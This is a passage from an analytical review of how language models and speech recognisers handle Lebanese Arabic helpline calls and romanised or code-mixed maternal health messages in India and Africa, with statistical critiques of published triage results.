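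That comparison changes both the model and the language. Comparing each model's results on the Arabic and English text isolates the effect of translation. Llama found six more high-risk calls in English than in Arabic, and its ROC-AUC rose by more than seven points, so the gain did not come only from flagging more calls. Qwen 14B also found more high-risk calls in English, but it flagged 23 calls there and 11 in Arabic, and its ROC-AUC fell. It may have found more only because its threshold for flagging a call was effectively lower in English.

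AceGPT 70B classified the calls equally well in Arabic and English, which suggests that a large model trained on enough Arabic doesn't need translation. Training on Arabic was evidently not enough by itself, because the smaller AceGPT gained more from translation than any other model. All five models date from around 2024, and newer general models score almost as well in Arabic as in English on exam questions, so Llama's gap of six calls may already be out of date.

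### Lower-severity risk

On the at-risk task, which covers a wish to be dead and suicidal thoughts without a method, the best macro-F1 was 78.63% in Arabic and 78.66% in English. Both scores reflect 59 correct answers out of 75. The English version identified two more of the 39 at-risk callers but also wrongly flagged two more callers. Only the smallest model gained much from translation, with its score rising from 59.8% to 77.3%.

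The best models were better at identifying high-risk calls than at-risk ones. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because people talk directly about a method or plan, whereas milder suicidal thoughts sound much like the general distress common in helpline calls.

Operators ask callers the Columbia questions during the call, so the transcripts presumably contain many of the questions and answers. A model that learned to find them would do well in either language, since set questions and short replies are easy to translate. It might do much worse on a call in which the operator never asked them. But one use Ma and colleagues propose is reminding operators to complete the assessment, and the test provides little evidence about calls where they had not.

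### Models without training, and small ones

The published zero-shot results are for AceGPT 70B on Arabic and Llama 70B on English. AceGPT identified none of the 18 high-risk callers and five of the 39 at-risk ones, while Llama identified 11 and 15, respectively. Because both the model and the language differ, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to Arabic. AceGPT's ROC-AUC was 58.9%, not far above chance, so a lower threshold would not have made it a good classifier. Fine-tuning on 237 of the helpline's calls raised its ROC-AUC to 90.6%, a far larger change than translation made to any model.

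The encoders did worse than the best LLMs on both tasks and in both languages. Multilingual BERT was the model described earlier that flagged all 75 callers on the at-risk task. Its thin coverage of Arabic is probably not the reason, because on the high-risk task it had the best macro-F1 of the four encoders that can process Arabic, at 72.8%. An encoder trained on Arabic dialect, based on MARBERT, also flagged almost everyone on the at-risk task. With only 298 training calls, fine-tuning an encoder seems unreliable whatever language it was trained on.

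Translating the calls into English did not clearly help the encoders. On the high-risk task, multilingual BERT found 14 callers using the Arabic calls, with 11 false alarms, and BERT-large found 14 using the English translations, with 12. On the at-risk task, the best macro-F1 was 69.3% in Arabic and 64.6% in English.

### What a difference of four calls can prove

Because both versions contain the same calls, the right test is McNemar's, which looks only at calls that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems are equally good, each such disagreement is like a coin toss. The best English system found four more high-risk calls than the best Arabic one, so there were at least four disagreements. If all of them favoured English, the exact two-sided p-value would be

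p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Any calls that only the Arabic system classified correctly would raise the p-value. The English system missed two calls, so there could be at most two of these, and with two, p would be 0.29. The headline difference therefore cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 level, whichever calls each system got wrong.

Llama's gain over its own Arabic result is a net six calls. The lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, but if seven calls improved and one worsened, it would be 0.070. AceGPT 8B has the largest net gain, eight calls, with a lowest possible p-value of 0.008. But it is one of five comparisons on the same 18 calls, and the largest of five differences will often look impressive by chance. The exact p-values can't be calculated because the paper does not publish the answers for each call. Ma and colleagues do not claim statistical significance and call their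 rankings descriptive.

Four features of the design add to the uncertainty:

- The researchers used a single division into training and test calls. Another division would have produced a different set of 18.
- The best model in each language is the one that scored highest on the test calls themselves, so its score is probably somewhat flattering.
- Nobody measured how many words the speech recogniser got wrong.
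- Calls with failed translations were missing from both versions.

The last of these favours translation. Incomplete translations removed 20 of 317 otherwise usable calls (6.3%) from the high-risk set. A model reading Arabic could have classified those calls, but a service that relied on the English could not. If translations fail equally often for high-risk callers, about one such caller would be missing for every 18 in the test. Counting that caller as missed lowers the English system's recall from 89% to about 84%. A service could avoid this loss by using the Arabic text whenever translation failed.

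Translation may also have helped because the translator, a model with 72 billion parameters, used context to repair misheard words as it turned broken transcripts into English sentences. The smallest classifier had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its improvement may owe as much to these repairs as to the change of language. To test this, researchers could have the same large model rewrite each transcript in clean Arabic, then run the classifier on that version. If the scores rose as much as they did with English, the change of language would not explain the improvement.

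### Translating first in other studies

A translator can also create false signs of risk. *To'oborni*, a common Lebanese endearment that parents say to their children, literally means "may you bury me". Translated word for word in a helpline transcript, it would look like a wish to die.

The most striking result in favour of translation comes from India. In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 phrases that people use for their mood in 11 languages, mostly from mental health professionals. Encoders turned the phrases into numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted them into four groups. The researchers checked whether these groups matched four states: depression, normal mood and two kinds of mania. Without translation, 31% of the phrases ended up in the right group, about the same as if every phrase had been labelled depression. After translation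 into English, 81% did when bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases, and 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

This probably overstates the problem. The algorithm had no mood labels to learn from, so it may have grouped the phrases partly by which of the 11 languages they were in, and translation removes those differences. A classifier trained on labelled phrases might still detect mood in the untranslated text, much as fine-tuning improved AceGPT's results on the Lebanese calls. The study is better evidence that translation quality matters. On a combined score where 1 is a perfect grouping, two translation systems built for Indian languages reached only 0.11, compared with 0.60 for Gemini. The benefit may not be specific to English either, because translating the psychiatrists' English into Chinese and using a Chinese encoder raised accuracy to 84%.

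*Translate, then Detect* (2025) found a similar dependence in detecting abusive comments. Translating first helped most in well-resourced languages and where translations were good. Low-resource languages, whose speakers have the most to gain from an English classifier, tend to get the worst translations.

Evidence from suicide research is weaker. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, used recordings of 600 Chinese teenagers, half of them at risk. LLMs summarised the signs of risk in each transcript, once in Chinese and once in English, and the researchers fine-tuned encoders on the summaries. On the development data, the best Chinese encoder was more accurate when the teenagers talked about their own distress (73% against 66%), while the best English one was more accurate when they described a picture of a face (64% against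 59%). On the final test, the combined systems, which also used the sound of the voice, scored 54% with Chinese text and 47% with English. Guessing would give about 50%, and a simpler baseline reached 61%. With about 100 teenagers in the test, these scores don't clearly show that either language is better or that either system works.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health*, by Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), measures how classification scores change when posts are machine-translated into English and then back into the original language. The researchers tested seven LLMs on posts about depression and suicide in six languages, and nearly all scores fell on the translated versions. On two sets of Arabic tweets, the best scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in F1. These results appear to be the strongest evidence against translation, but they do not directly test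 translate-then-classify, which translates the text once and uses the model in English.

Another model, Gemma 2, scored exactly 0.20 lower in 21 of its 24 comparisons, across all six languages. This is hard to explain, because translation quality varied a great deal between those languages and one would expect the losses to vary too. Until someone explains the pattern, the study is weak evidence of how much translation lowers scores.

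### How well recognisers hear Lebanese Arabic

Every result on the Lebanese calls depends on a transcript that may be badly wrong. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken.

The error rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser invents enough words. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recognisers on standard Arabic and eight dialects, and all 12 did worst on Lebanese. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 45% on Lebanese and 15% on standard Arabic. Microsoft's recogniser did best on Lebanese, with 23%. Khaled and colleagues work for a company that sells one of the 12, but their product made more errors than Microsoft's on Lebanese, which made up less than 2% of the dialect-labelled Arabic speech they had trained it on.

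University researchers obtained lower error rates. In *Arab Voices*, Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) report 29% for Whisper large-v3 on Lebanese, 16% on standard Arabic, and 22% for the best system on Lebanese. They used different recordings and may have used different rules for counting a spelling as wrong. In *What Is in a WER?*, Hamed (2026) found that standardising the spelling of Sudanese Arabic lowered error rates by 5 to 13 percentage points, even though the recogniser had identified the same words.

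At an error rate of 29% to 45%, the median Lebanese call would contain roughly 210 to 330 errors. The helpline's adapted settings may have produced fewer errors than standard Whisper, but crying, overlapping voices and a poor phone line may have added more. The error rate could be even higher for young callers. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) reports an error rate of 66% with Whisper large-v3 for Levantine-speaking children aged 6 to 12.

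Some of these errors are harmless differences in spelling, and others change the meaning. Sullivan and colleagues warn that Whisper may lean towards standard Arabic because it learned from subtitles, which are usually written in standard Arabic. In a Jordanian example from *SHAMS* (2026), the speaker asks, roughly, "You want me to cut off my livelihood with my own hands?" Whisper's transcript is in tidy standard Arabic and means "Do you want me to put my livelihood in your hands?" A translator would turn that into good English, with no sign that the speaker had said something else. In other examples, a recogniser adapted to Levantine speech kept the spoken forms.

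### Health conversations in other languages

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight speech recognisers on 162 real interviews that staff at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru had recorded on mobile phones. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. Whisper's error rates were 47%, 72% and 99%, and in Kannada it left out about three quarters of the words. The interviews in each language were different conversations with different patients, so language alone may not explain the gaps.

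In the same study, one speech recogniser had a median error rate of 57% for patients and 50% for doctors. Patients tend to speak in fragments and use local words, while doctors use predictable phrases. If the same holds on a helpline, the transcript will be less accurate for the caller, whose risk the model is supposed to judge, than for the counsellor. Error rates were also higher for patients without a university degree (43%) than for graduates (38%).

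Error rates are higher again in languages with very little recorded speech. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings about sexual and reproductive health in three languages of Ghana. Recognisers built for each language had word error rates of 56% in Dagbani, 62% in Twi and 64% in Ewe. The researchers then fine-tuned a small general model on about 90,000 Bible recordings, the largest good source available. On a separate set of health recordings, its error rate fell from 109% to 65% in Ewe, but only to 88% in Dagbani and 95% in Twi.

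Moore and colleagues also asked native speakers to read only the transcript and choose the speaker's emotion from a list of 24. They chose correctly in 16 of 120 cases with the fine-tuned model's transcripts and in eight with the original model's. Guessing would give about five. The readers were not shown accurate transcripts for comparison, so part of the loss may come from not hearing the voice rather than from transcription errors. Either way, such transcripts would be a poor basis for judging distress.

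More transcribed speech improves recognition, at least for general speech. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four recognisers on increasing amounts of data in 13 languages. Whisper's error rate in Luganda fell from 99% with one hour of speech to 30% with 50 hours and 20% with 200. The Luganda recordings were read speech, which is easier to recognise than conversation. In Bemba, where the recordings were conversations, the best system still got 36% of words wrong after 100 hours. The 383 Lebanese calls total between 32 and 64 hours. Kumar and colleagues estimate that manual transcription takes five to eight hours per hour of audio, so transcribing 50 hours would take 250 to 400 hours, and only people with permission to hear the calls could do it.

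### Counting the errors that matter

Ma and colleagues suggest transcribing a small sample of calls by hand, which would be much cheaper. Twenty calls would take two or three working days. An overall error rate would not be enough, because a recogniser can get nearly every word right and still reverse the meaning. On a crisis line, it could drop the "don't" from "I don't want to die". Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". They had two clinicians judge 298 faulty transcriptions from English-language consultations and found that word error rate was only weakly related to whether an error changed the clinicians' understanding of the patient.

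*Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa medical speech, offers a more useful measure for languages without specialised software. It uses a list of 66 medical terms, drawn up with experts' help, and measures the share of their occurrences that the recogniser missed. A helpline could do the same with phrases about death, methods and hopelessness, and could add negations. The Arabic lexicon for SR-BERT might be a starting point.

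*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) concludes that people checking transcripts would probably find many of the errors very hard to spot, because the wrong words often look plausible. The Lebanese lifeline keeps its recordings, so a supervisor who receives an alarm could listen to the call instead of relying on the transcript. But this would not help callers whom the model fails to flag because the recogniser transcribed their words wrongly. To find them, the helpline would also have to listen to a random sample of unflagged calls.

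## Maternal health messages in native and Latin script

Typed questions avoid speech recognition errors, but a model still has to handle the way people spell. In India, many people type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters instead of the language's own script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested eight LLMs on real messages to a maternal health service. Every model did worse on romanised text than on native script. Most of the drop in performance came from routine questions, though, and the best models missed about a third of the emergencies in either script.

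### Hindi in Latin letters

In one of the messages, "Tika kb lgega isko", a user asks when a child will get a vaccine. The user shortened *kab lagega* ("when will it be given") to "kb lgega", and another user spelled *tika* ("vaccine") as "teka". Hindi spelling is far more standardized in Devanagari, the language's usual script. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the Latin alphabet, whose 26 letters have to represent many more native characters. It also cites a 2014 analysis of Hindi-English social media, in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari.

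High fertility, the splitting of words into many pieces, is probably not the cause. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes RomanSetu, a method that romanises text before giving it to English-centred models. Romanising cut the number of pieces per word to between a quarter and a half of what it had been, and the models did as well as on native script in a range of tasks. But the program romanises a word the same way every time, unlike people typing on their phones.

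Models may also store information about a language separately for each script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap between a model's internal representations of native and romanised text, even though larger models could translate romanised text into English. If information is stored separately, a model that learned about pregnancy symptoms from Devanagari text may not fully apply that information to the same words in Latin letters.

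An earlier version of the study by Khullar and colleagues offers another measure, the model's uncertainty about each next token:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p, over all possible next tokens.

For one open model, this measure averaged 3.6 bits in native script and 5.6 bits in romanised text. English scored 4.9 bits, more than native script, although models generally handle English best. Tokens in different scripts also cover different amounts of text, so the measure is weak evidence of which script is harder to understand.

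### 3,153 messages and three labels

The messages came from an unnamed Indian nonprofit that answers pregnant women, mothers and caregivers on WhatsApp. From about 133,000 conversations, Khullar and colleagues drew 3,153 single messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. People labelled each one:

- **Emergency** if it described, or could plausibly describe, symptoms that need urgent care
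- **Non-emergency** if it clearly did not, as with questions about diet or sleep
- **Insufficient information** if nobody could tell, as with "I am a BP patient"

Two independent labels matched for 87.5% of a check sample of 200 messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, about the same as for Sahar's risk labels. Only 2.4% of all the messages belonged in the third class.

The models worked zero-shot, with a set of triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms in their instructions. The main score was weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the three classes in proportion to their size:

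weighted F1 = Σ (cases in class / all cases) × F1 of class.

Weighted F1 can barely change while the number of emergencies found changes much more. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on 500 messages with four different sets of instructions, weighted F1 stayed between 75.6% and 76.7%, but recall for emergencies ranged from 48% to 61%.

The table gives the share of each language's messages that were in Latin letters, and the weighted F1 of two models.

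| Language | Romanised | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3 80B, native | Qwen3 80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82% | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Telugu | 73% | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| Punjabi | 64% | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Kannada | 45% | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Nepali | 41% | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Marathi | 39% | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |

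Across all languages, the five best models (these two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) lost between one and eight points on romanised text. Smaller models generally lost more. Sarvam-M, which its developers optimised for Indian languages, lost almost seven points. The largest gap for any one model in any one language was 24 points. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be smaller in today's best models.

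Individual figures in such a table are unreliable. GPT-4o's gap in Marathi was 16 points in the earlier version of the study and four in the later one. In the earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 17 points in Marathi and 18 in Kannada, but only three in Hindi.

### The same content in both scripts

People who type in Latin script may also ask different questions, or briefer ones. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts about possible emergencies from HealthBench, a collection of health questions that physicians had sorted by urgency. They used GPT-4o to translate each prompt into all six languages, in both native and Latin script. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the Latin-script versions than on the native-script ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about three points lower.

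Script alone can therefore lower a model's score. How far it explains the gap on real messages is harder to tell, because GPT-4o's romanised Hindi is presumably much tidier than "kb lgega". The researchers also tested this the other way round, by having GPT-4o rewrite the real messages before classification:

| Text given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3 80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, as written | 78.5 | 78.2 |
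| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Romanised, as written | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting the script raised the score by four points for GPT-4o and by more than seven for Qwen, which closed nearly all of the gap. It also worked slightly better than translating into English. Translation lowered the scores for native-script messages, although it had helped most models on the Lebanese calls.

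GPT-4o has to identify the word "lgega" before it can convert it to Devanagari, so Qwen benefits from GPT-4o's interpretation of the message. This hardly matters for a service, since the improvement is real either way, but it means that the test can't separate the effect of the alphabet from that of irregular spelling.

### Misread, or understood and mislabelled

A model can fail on a romanised message because it misreads the text. In one Punjabi example, a woman writes that she is seven months pregnant and cannot feel the baby moving, but the model's reasoning describes a seven-month-old baby that does not move. A model can also interpret a message correctly but label it wrongly. GPT-4o described a romanised Hindi question about what to do in the eighth month as a general inquiry with no symptoms, then labelled it "insufficient information".

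To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers had Qwen3 32B write out its reasoning in English, and another LLM judged whether that reasoning captured the message. The judge agreed with human raters in 86% of a small sample, but in only 75% for Nepali. The researchers then kept only the pairs of prompts that the model had understood in both scripts, out of a possible 453 per language.

| Language | Pairs kept | Share of 453 | Weighted F1, native minus romanised |
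|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | 72% | −0.8 |
| Marathi | 263 | 58% | 8.9 |
| Nepali | 257 | 57% | 4.7 |
| Telugu | 174 | 38% | 1.0 |
| Kannada | 145 | 32% | 11.2 |

Overall, a gap of 3.8 points remained among messages the model seemed to have understood. Khullar and colleagues stress this finding because a service that checks only whether a model can paraphrase romanised messages would miss the errors behind this gap.

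The pairs that dropped out, 44% of the total, are at least as important. Most of them presumably dropped out because the model misread at least one version. In Telugu, more than 60% of pairs were lost and the rest show almost no gap, so misreading is probably the main problem there. Kannada seems to have both problems. These results come from one fairly small model, and a written explanation may not reflect what determined the label. Any misreading the judge overlooked also stays in the table and looks like a failure to act.

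### What the gap consists of

Averaged over four of the best models, the labels on the real messages were as follows.

| True label and model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
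| Non-emergency, labelled non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised emergencies almost equally often in both scripts, but out of 1,000 routine questions, they labelled 160 fewer correctly when the text was romanised. They labelled about 124 of those "insufficient information" and raised false alarms on the other 36.

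If a model labels a message "insufficient information", the service probably asks for more detail, which takes time and some patience for someone with a routine question and delays help for someone with an emergency. That delay is still safer than a "non-emergency" label, which could bring an automatic reply about diet. Users of native script fared worse on this measure, because the models labelled 212 of every 1,000 of their emergencies "non-emergency", compared with 153 of every 1,000 romanised ones.

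The English results complicate this explanation for the routine questions. English messages are already in their usual script, yet the models labelled 20.2% of the routine ones too vague, much closer to the romanised rate than to the native-script rate. Perhaps people who type in Latin letters write more tersely in any language (one English message is "8month pregnancy tips"). The instructions may also contribute, since in one published version the model is instructed to choose "insufficient information" when a message is "so vague that no symptoms can be matched at all". A question about the eighth month contains no symptoms, so a model that applied this rule too literally would get it wrong. The rule was the same for every script, so it can't explain the gap alone, but clearer wording might prevent many of these errors in every script.

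The near-equal recall for emergencies also hides large differences between languages:

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3 80B, native | Qwen3 80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
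| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |

Both models found more of the emergencies in romanised messages than in native-script ones in Marathi, but fewer in Hindi and Punjabi. Their weighted F1 in Marathi was nevertheless lower on romanised messages. Marathi and Kannada supply 48% of the native-script messages but only 21% of the romanised ones, and the models' low recall on native-script messages in these two languages pulls down the native-script average.

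Weighting each language's recall by its number of messages gives an estimate of how this mix affects the results, assuming that emergencies are equally common in every language. With each script's own mix of languages, GPT-4o's recall would be about 60% in native script and 64% in romanised text. With the romanised mix applied to both, it would be 67% in native script and 64% in romanised text. Qwen's recall in native script would rise from 65% to 71%, while its recall in romanised text would stay at 64%. The models therefore seem to miss more emergencies in romanised text, which is not visible in the pooled figures. The excess of native-script emergencies labelled "non-emergency" might shrink in the same way, but checking that would require figures for each language.

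The samples are small for drawing conclusions about a single language. The recall figures for romanised Nepali are all consistent with a total of 41 emergencies. If that is the total, GPT-4o's recall of 66% has a 95% interval of 51% to 78%.

### A second look at uncertain messages

Khullar and colleagues' remedy has two passes. The model first labels every message with the ordinary instructions. The messages it is uncertain about then get a second pass with instructions that deal explicitly with the script. With GPT-4o, 24% of messages went to the second pass, and with Qwen3 80B, 16%. The researchers also tried the new instructions on every message. Plain averages over the six languages, for romanised text only, are:

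| Method | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergency recall | Qwen3 80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3 80B, emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 73.8 | 62.5% | 66.9 | 63.9% |
| New instructions for every message | 76.7 | 50.8% | 76.5 | 65.3% |
| Two passes | 81.4 | 68.7% | 74.6 | 73.2% |

Giving everyone the new instructions raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 by three points, but the model found 12 fewer emergencies in every 100. A service that tracked only weighted F1 would have adopted the change. With Qwen, too, the method with the highest weighted F1 did not find the most emergencies.

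The two-pass method improved both scores in all six languages for both models. It also improved most native-script results, so part of the benefit may come from looking twice at hard messages. The average gap between scripts fell from 5.8 points to 1.2 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 7 for Qwen. The models still missed between a quarter and a third of the romanised emergencies, which is too many for a service where nobody reads the messages labelled as routine.

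### Two million extra errors?

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at their partner organisation. Their calculation is

41 million people × 56% romanised × 8.5% penalty ≈ 1.95 million.

The 41 million are all the caregivers and patients that the organisation's programmes have reached in nine Indian states since 2014. The estimate assumes that each of them sends one message for a model to triage, but many may never have used the WhatsApp service. If the 133,000 conversations in the study's corpus each contained one triaged message, the same percentages would give about 6,300 extra errors.

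The 56% is the share of romanised messages in a sample stratified to cover every language. The true share depends on how many people use each language, and it could be well above 56% if most of them write in Hindi. The 8.5% is an average loss in F1, not the share of messages with a new error. The loss would be much lower with the best models. If the pattern in the real messages holds, most of the extra errors would be routine questions judged too vague.

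If the penalty is taken at face value, there would be about 85 extra errors in every 1,000 romanised messages. This rate is more useful to a service than the total because the service can multiply it by the number of romanised messages it receives.

### MATRI, an assistant in English, Hindi and Assamese

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India that does not leave triage to a single LLM. It handles a message in four steps:

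1. A program looks for signs of the stage, such as a week of pregnancy or a recent birth.
2. Fixed rules search for explicit dangers, such as heavy bleeding or talk of suicide. If none applies, an encoder compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A close match brings an expert-written reply instead of a generated one.
3. Otherwise, the system searches Indian health guidelines for relevant passages, using the message in its original language.
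4. An LLM drafts an answer from those passages, and a last check can still replace the draft with an emergency reply.

Experts wrote 150 patient profiles, and the team tested queries based on them in each language. In every set, 45 cases needed care immediately, 45 needed it the same day, and 60 needed neither. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
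|---|---|---|---|
| Cases needing care that the system escalated, of 90 | 82 | 80 | 77 |
| Immediate emergencies missed altogether, of 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Immediate emergencies given only same-day advice, of 45 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms, of 60 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Assamese has far less text for training models than Hindi or English, and the system escalated five fewer cases in Assamese than in English. Even if every disagreement between the two languages favoured English, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so chance could explain the difference. The three missed emergencies in Assamese are worrying, but the system gave the right urgency to almost the same number of immediate emergencies in each language: 40 in English, 38 in Hindi and 39 in Assamese.

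The last check produced 160 of the system's 263 alarms, all on messages that the rules and the symptom matching had let through. A service that copied only the first layer would miss many more emergencies.

These queries came from profiles, and real messages are shorter and messier. Jha and colleagues also ran 781 real questions through the system. Seventeen triggered an expert-written reply, and experts judged 15 of those decisions correct, including all four emergency alarms. They did not review the remaining messages for missed emergencies in the same way, so this test gives no estimate of recall. At the 13% false alarm rate from the profile test, the system would have raised about 100 false alarms, far more than the 17 replies it triggered. Either everyday questions are much easier to recognise as harmless than the test queries, or the 17 do not include alarms from the last check.

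The expert-written replies were at first only in English, so a Hindi speaker could get an answer in Hindi to a routine question but an English text after describing heavy bleeding. Jha and colleagues noticed this when scores for replying in the user's language got worse, and concluded that the service needed translated versions of the replies.

The stage at which the system translated messages also made a small difference. When the team translated them before searching the guidelines, an LLM judge rated the answers 0.04 to 0.05 points lower on a three-point scale for correctness and for flagging emergencies. Though small, these differences fit the finding from *Script Gap* that translation into English can lose clinical detail.

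In a randomised pilot that began in February 2026, about 15,000 users got MATRI and another 15,000 kept the platform's older question-answering system. Over 14 days, MATRI users sent an average of 1.14 meaningful messages each, compared with 0.72 in the other group, and more of their messages mentioned symptoms. They may have found the answers more useful, or they may have needed more follow-up questions to get a useful answer. The pilot has not yet measured whether anyone sought care sooner, and its main results do not separate English, Hindi and Assamese speakers.

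### English with Zulu, English with Swahili

Mixing languages can make romanised text easier for a model. In the earlier version of *Script Gap*, the average F1 was 80.3% on romanised messages that also contained another language, usually English, and 70.4% on those that did not. From a word like "vaccine" or "month", the model can identify the topic of a message even if it misreads the rest.

The mixture causes more problems for tools that must first identify a message's language. In *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages*, Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues (2019) studied 182,000 questions to MomConnect, South Africa's national message service for pregnant women. Native speakers checked a random sample of 400 and found that about 11% mixed languages, most often English and Zulu. An automatic language detector labelled 77.5% of the sample correctly.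 Labelling every message English would have been correct for 76.5%, or four fewer messages.

Only 56% of people had registered in English in 2017, but 76.5% of the sampled questions were entirely in English. Some people may write in English because they expect a better answer, and others who prefer Zulu may not write at all. A performance gap calculated from the messages would not include people who didn't write.

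The nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya, in English and Swahili. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used its messages to make a comparison that the Hebrew studies lack. In *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (2023), they trained several models to sort mixed English and Swahili messages into 58 topics, each with its own level of urgency. Helpdesk staff had labelled 107,714 messages, and the researchers used 80% of them for training.

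| Model | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Translation into English, then a commercial classifier | 67.1% |
| Multilingual BERT | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on English | 72.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa base, 100 languages | 73.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa large, not adapted | 76.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa large, adapted to the service's messages | 77.4% |

The English model did as well as multilingual BERT and was less than a point behind the multilingual model of similar size. With about 86,000 labelled examples, it evidently learned enough Swahili for this task, and the English words in the messages must have helped. Most helplines have far fewer labels. Domain adaptation on 940,000 unlabelled messages added about one point to the large model's score and more than two to the small one's. Translating the messages first gave the worst results, perhaps partly because Google Translate was weak in Swahili at the time, though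 the commercial classifier was also trained on different data.

PROMPTS has since moved to an LLM. *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* introduces UlizaMama, a model based on Llama 3 that answers over 12,000 questions a day in Kenya, with an automatic auditor checking its replies. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a cluster-randomised trial of the service, the helpdesk answers about 86% of cases automatically and passes the rest to staff. At 12,000 questions a day, that would be more than 10,000 automatic answers, and an error in 1% of them would reach about 100 people. There seems to be no public breakdown of the automatic answers' accuracy for English, Swahili and mixed messages.

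In the Swahili part of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Kenya's AI safety institute found that models sometimes misinterpreted questions and often mixed English into their Swahili replies. The questions were not about pregnancy, but the results give some reason to check how models handle maternal health messages.

Another recent evaluation, from Nigeria, shows that training a model on local health material can also make it worse. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for the two subjects, and two physicians rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The maternal health model scored 4.27 out of 5, and the original scored 4.07. The vaccination model scored about 5% lower than the original, and the physicians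 flagged almost three times as many critical problems in its answers. A doctor prepared about a third of the maternal training material, while an LLM generated 89% of the vaccination material from web pages. The two physicians were co-authors, and the study did not compare languages.

*Dialogues of delivery* contains 3,694 maternal health questions with answers, each in English, Swahili, Luganda and Runyankore, based on data from two health facilities in western Uganda. Researchers could use it to compare a model's performance directly across these languages in East Africa, by giving the model the same question in all four and having clinicians rate the replies. They would need to label the questions by urgency before testing triage, and add the abbreviations and mixed languages of real messages to test how well the model handles the way people actually text.

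## One emergency described in thirty languages

Researchers can invent an emergency, describe it in several languages and check whether a model's answer changes. Any change can't come from differences between the people writing, as it can in the real maternal health messages that Khullar and colleagues collected. The translated Lebanese calls also kept the content fixed, but in only two languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) used thirty languages in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*.

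### A gas leak with five different labels

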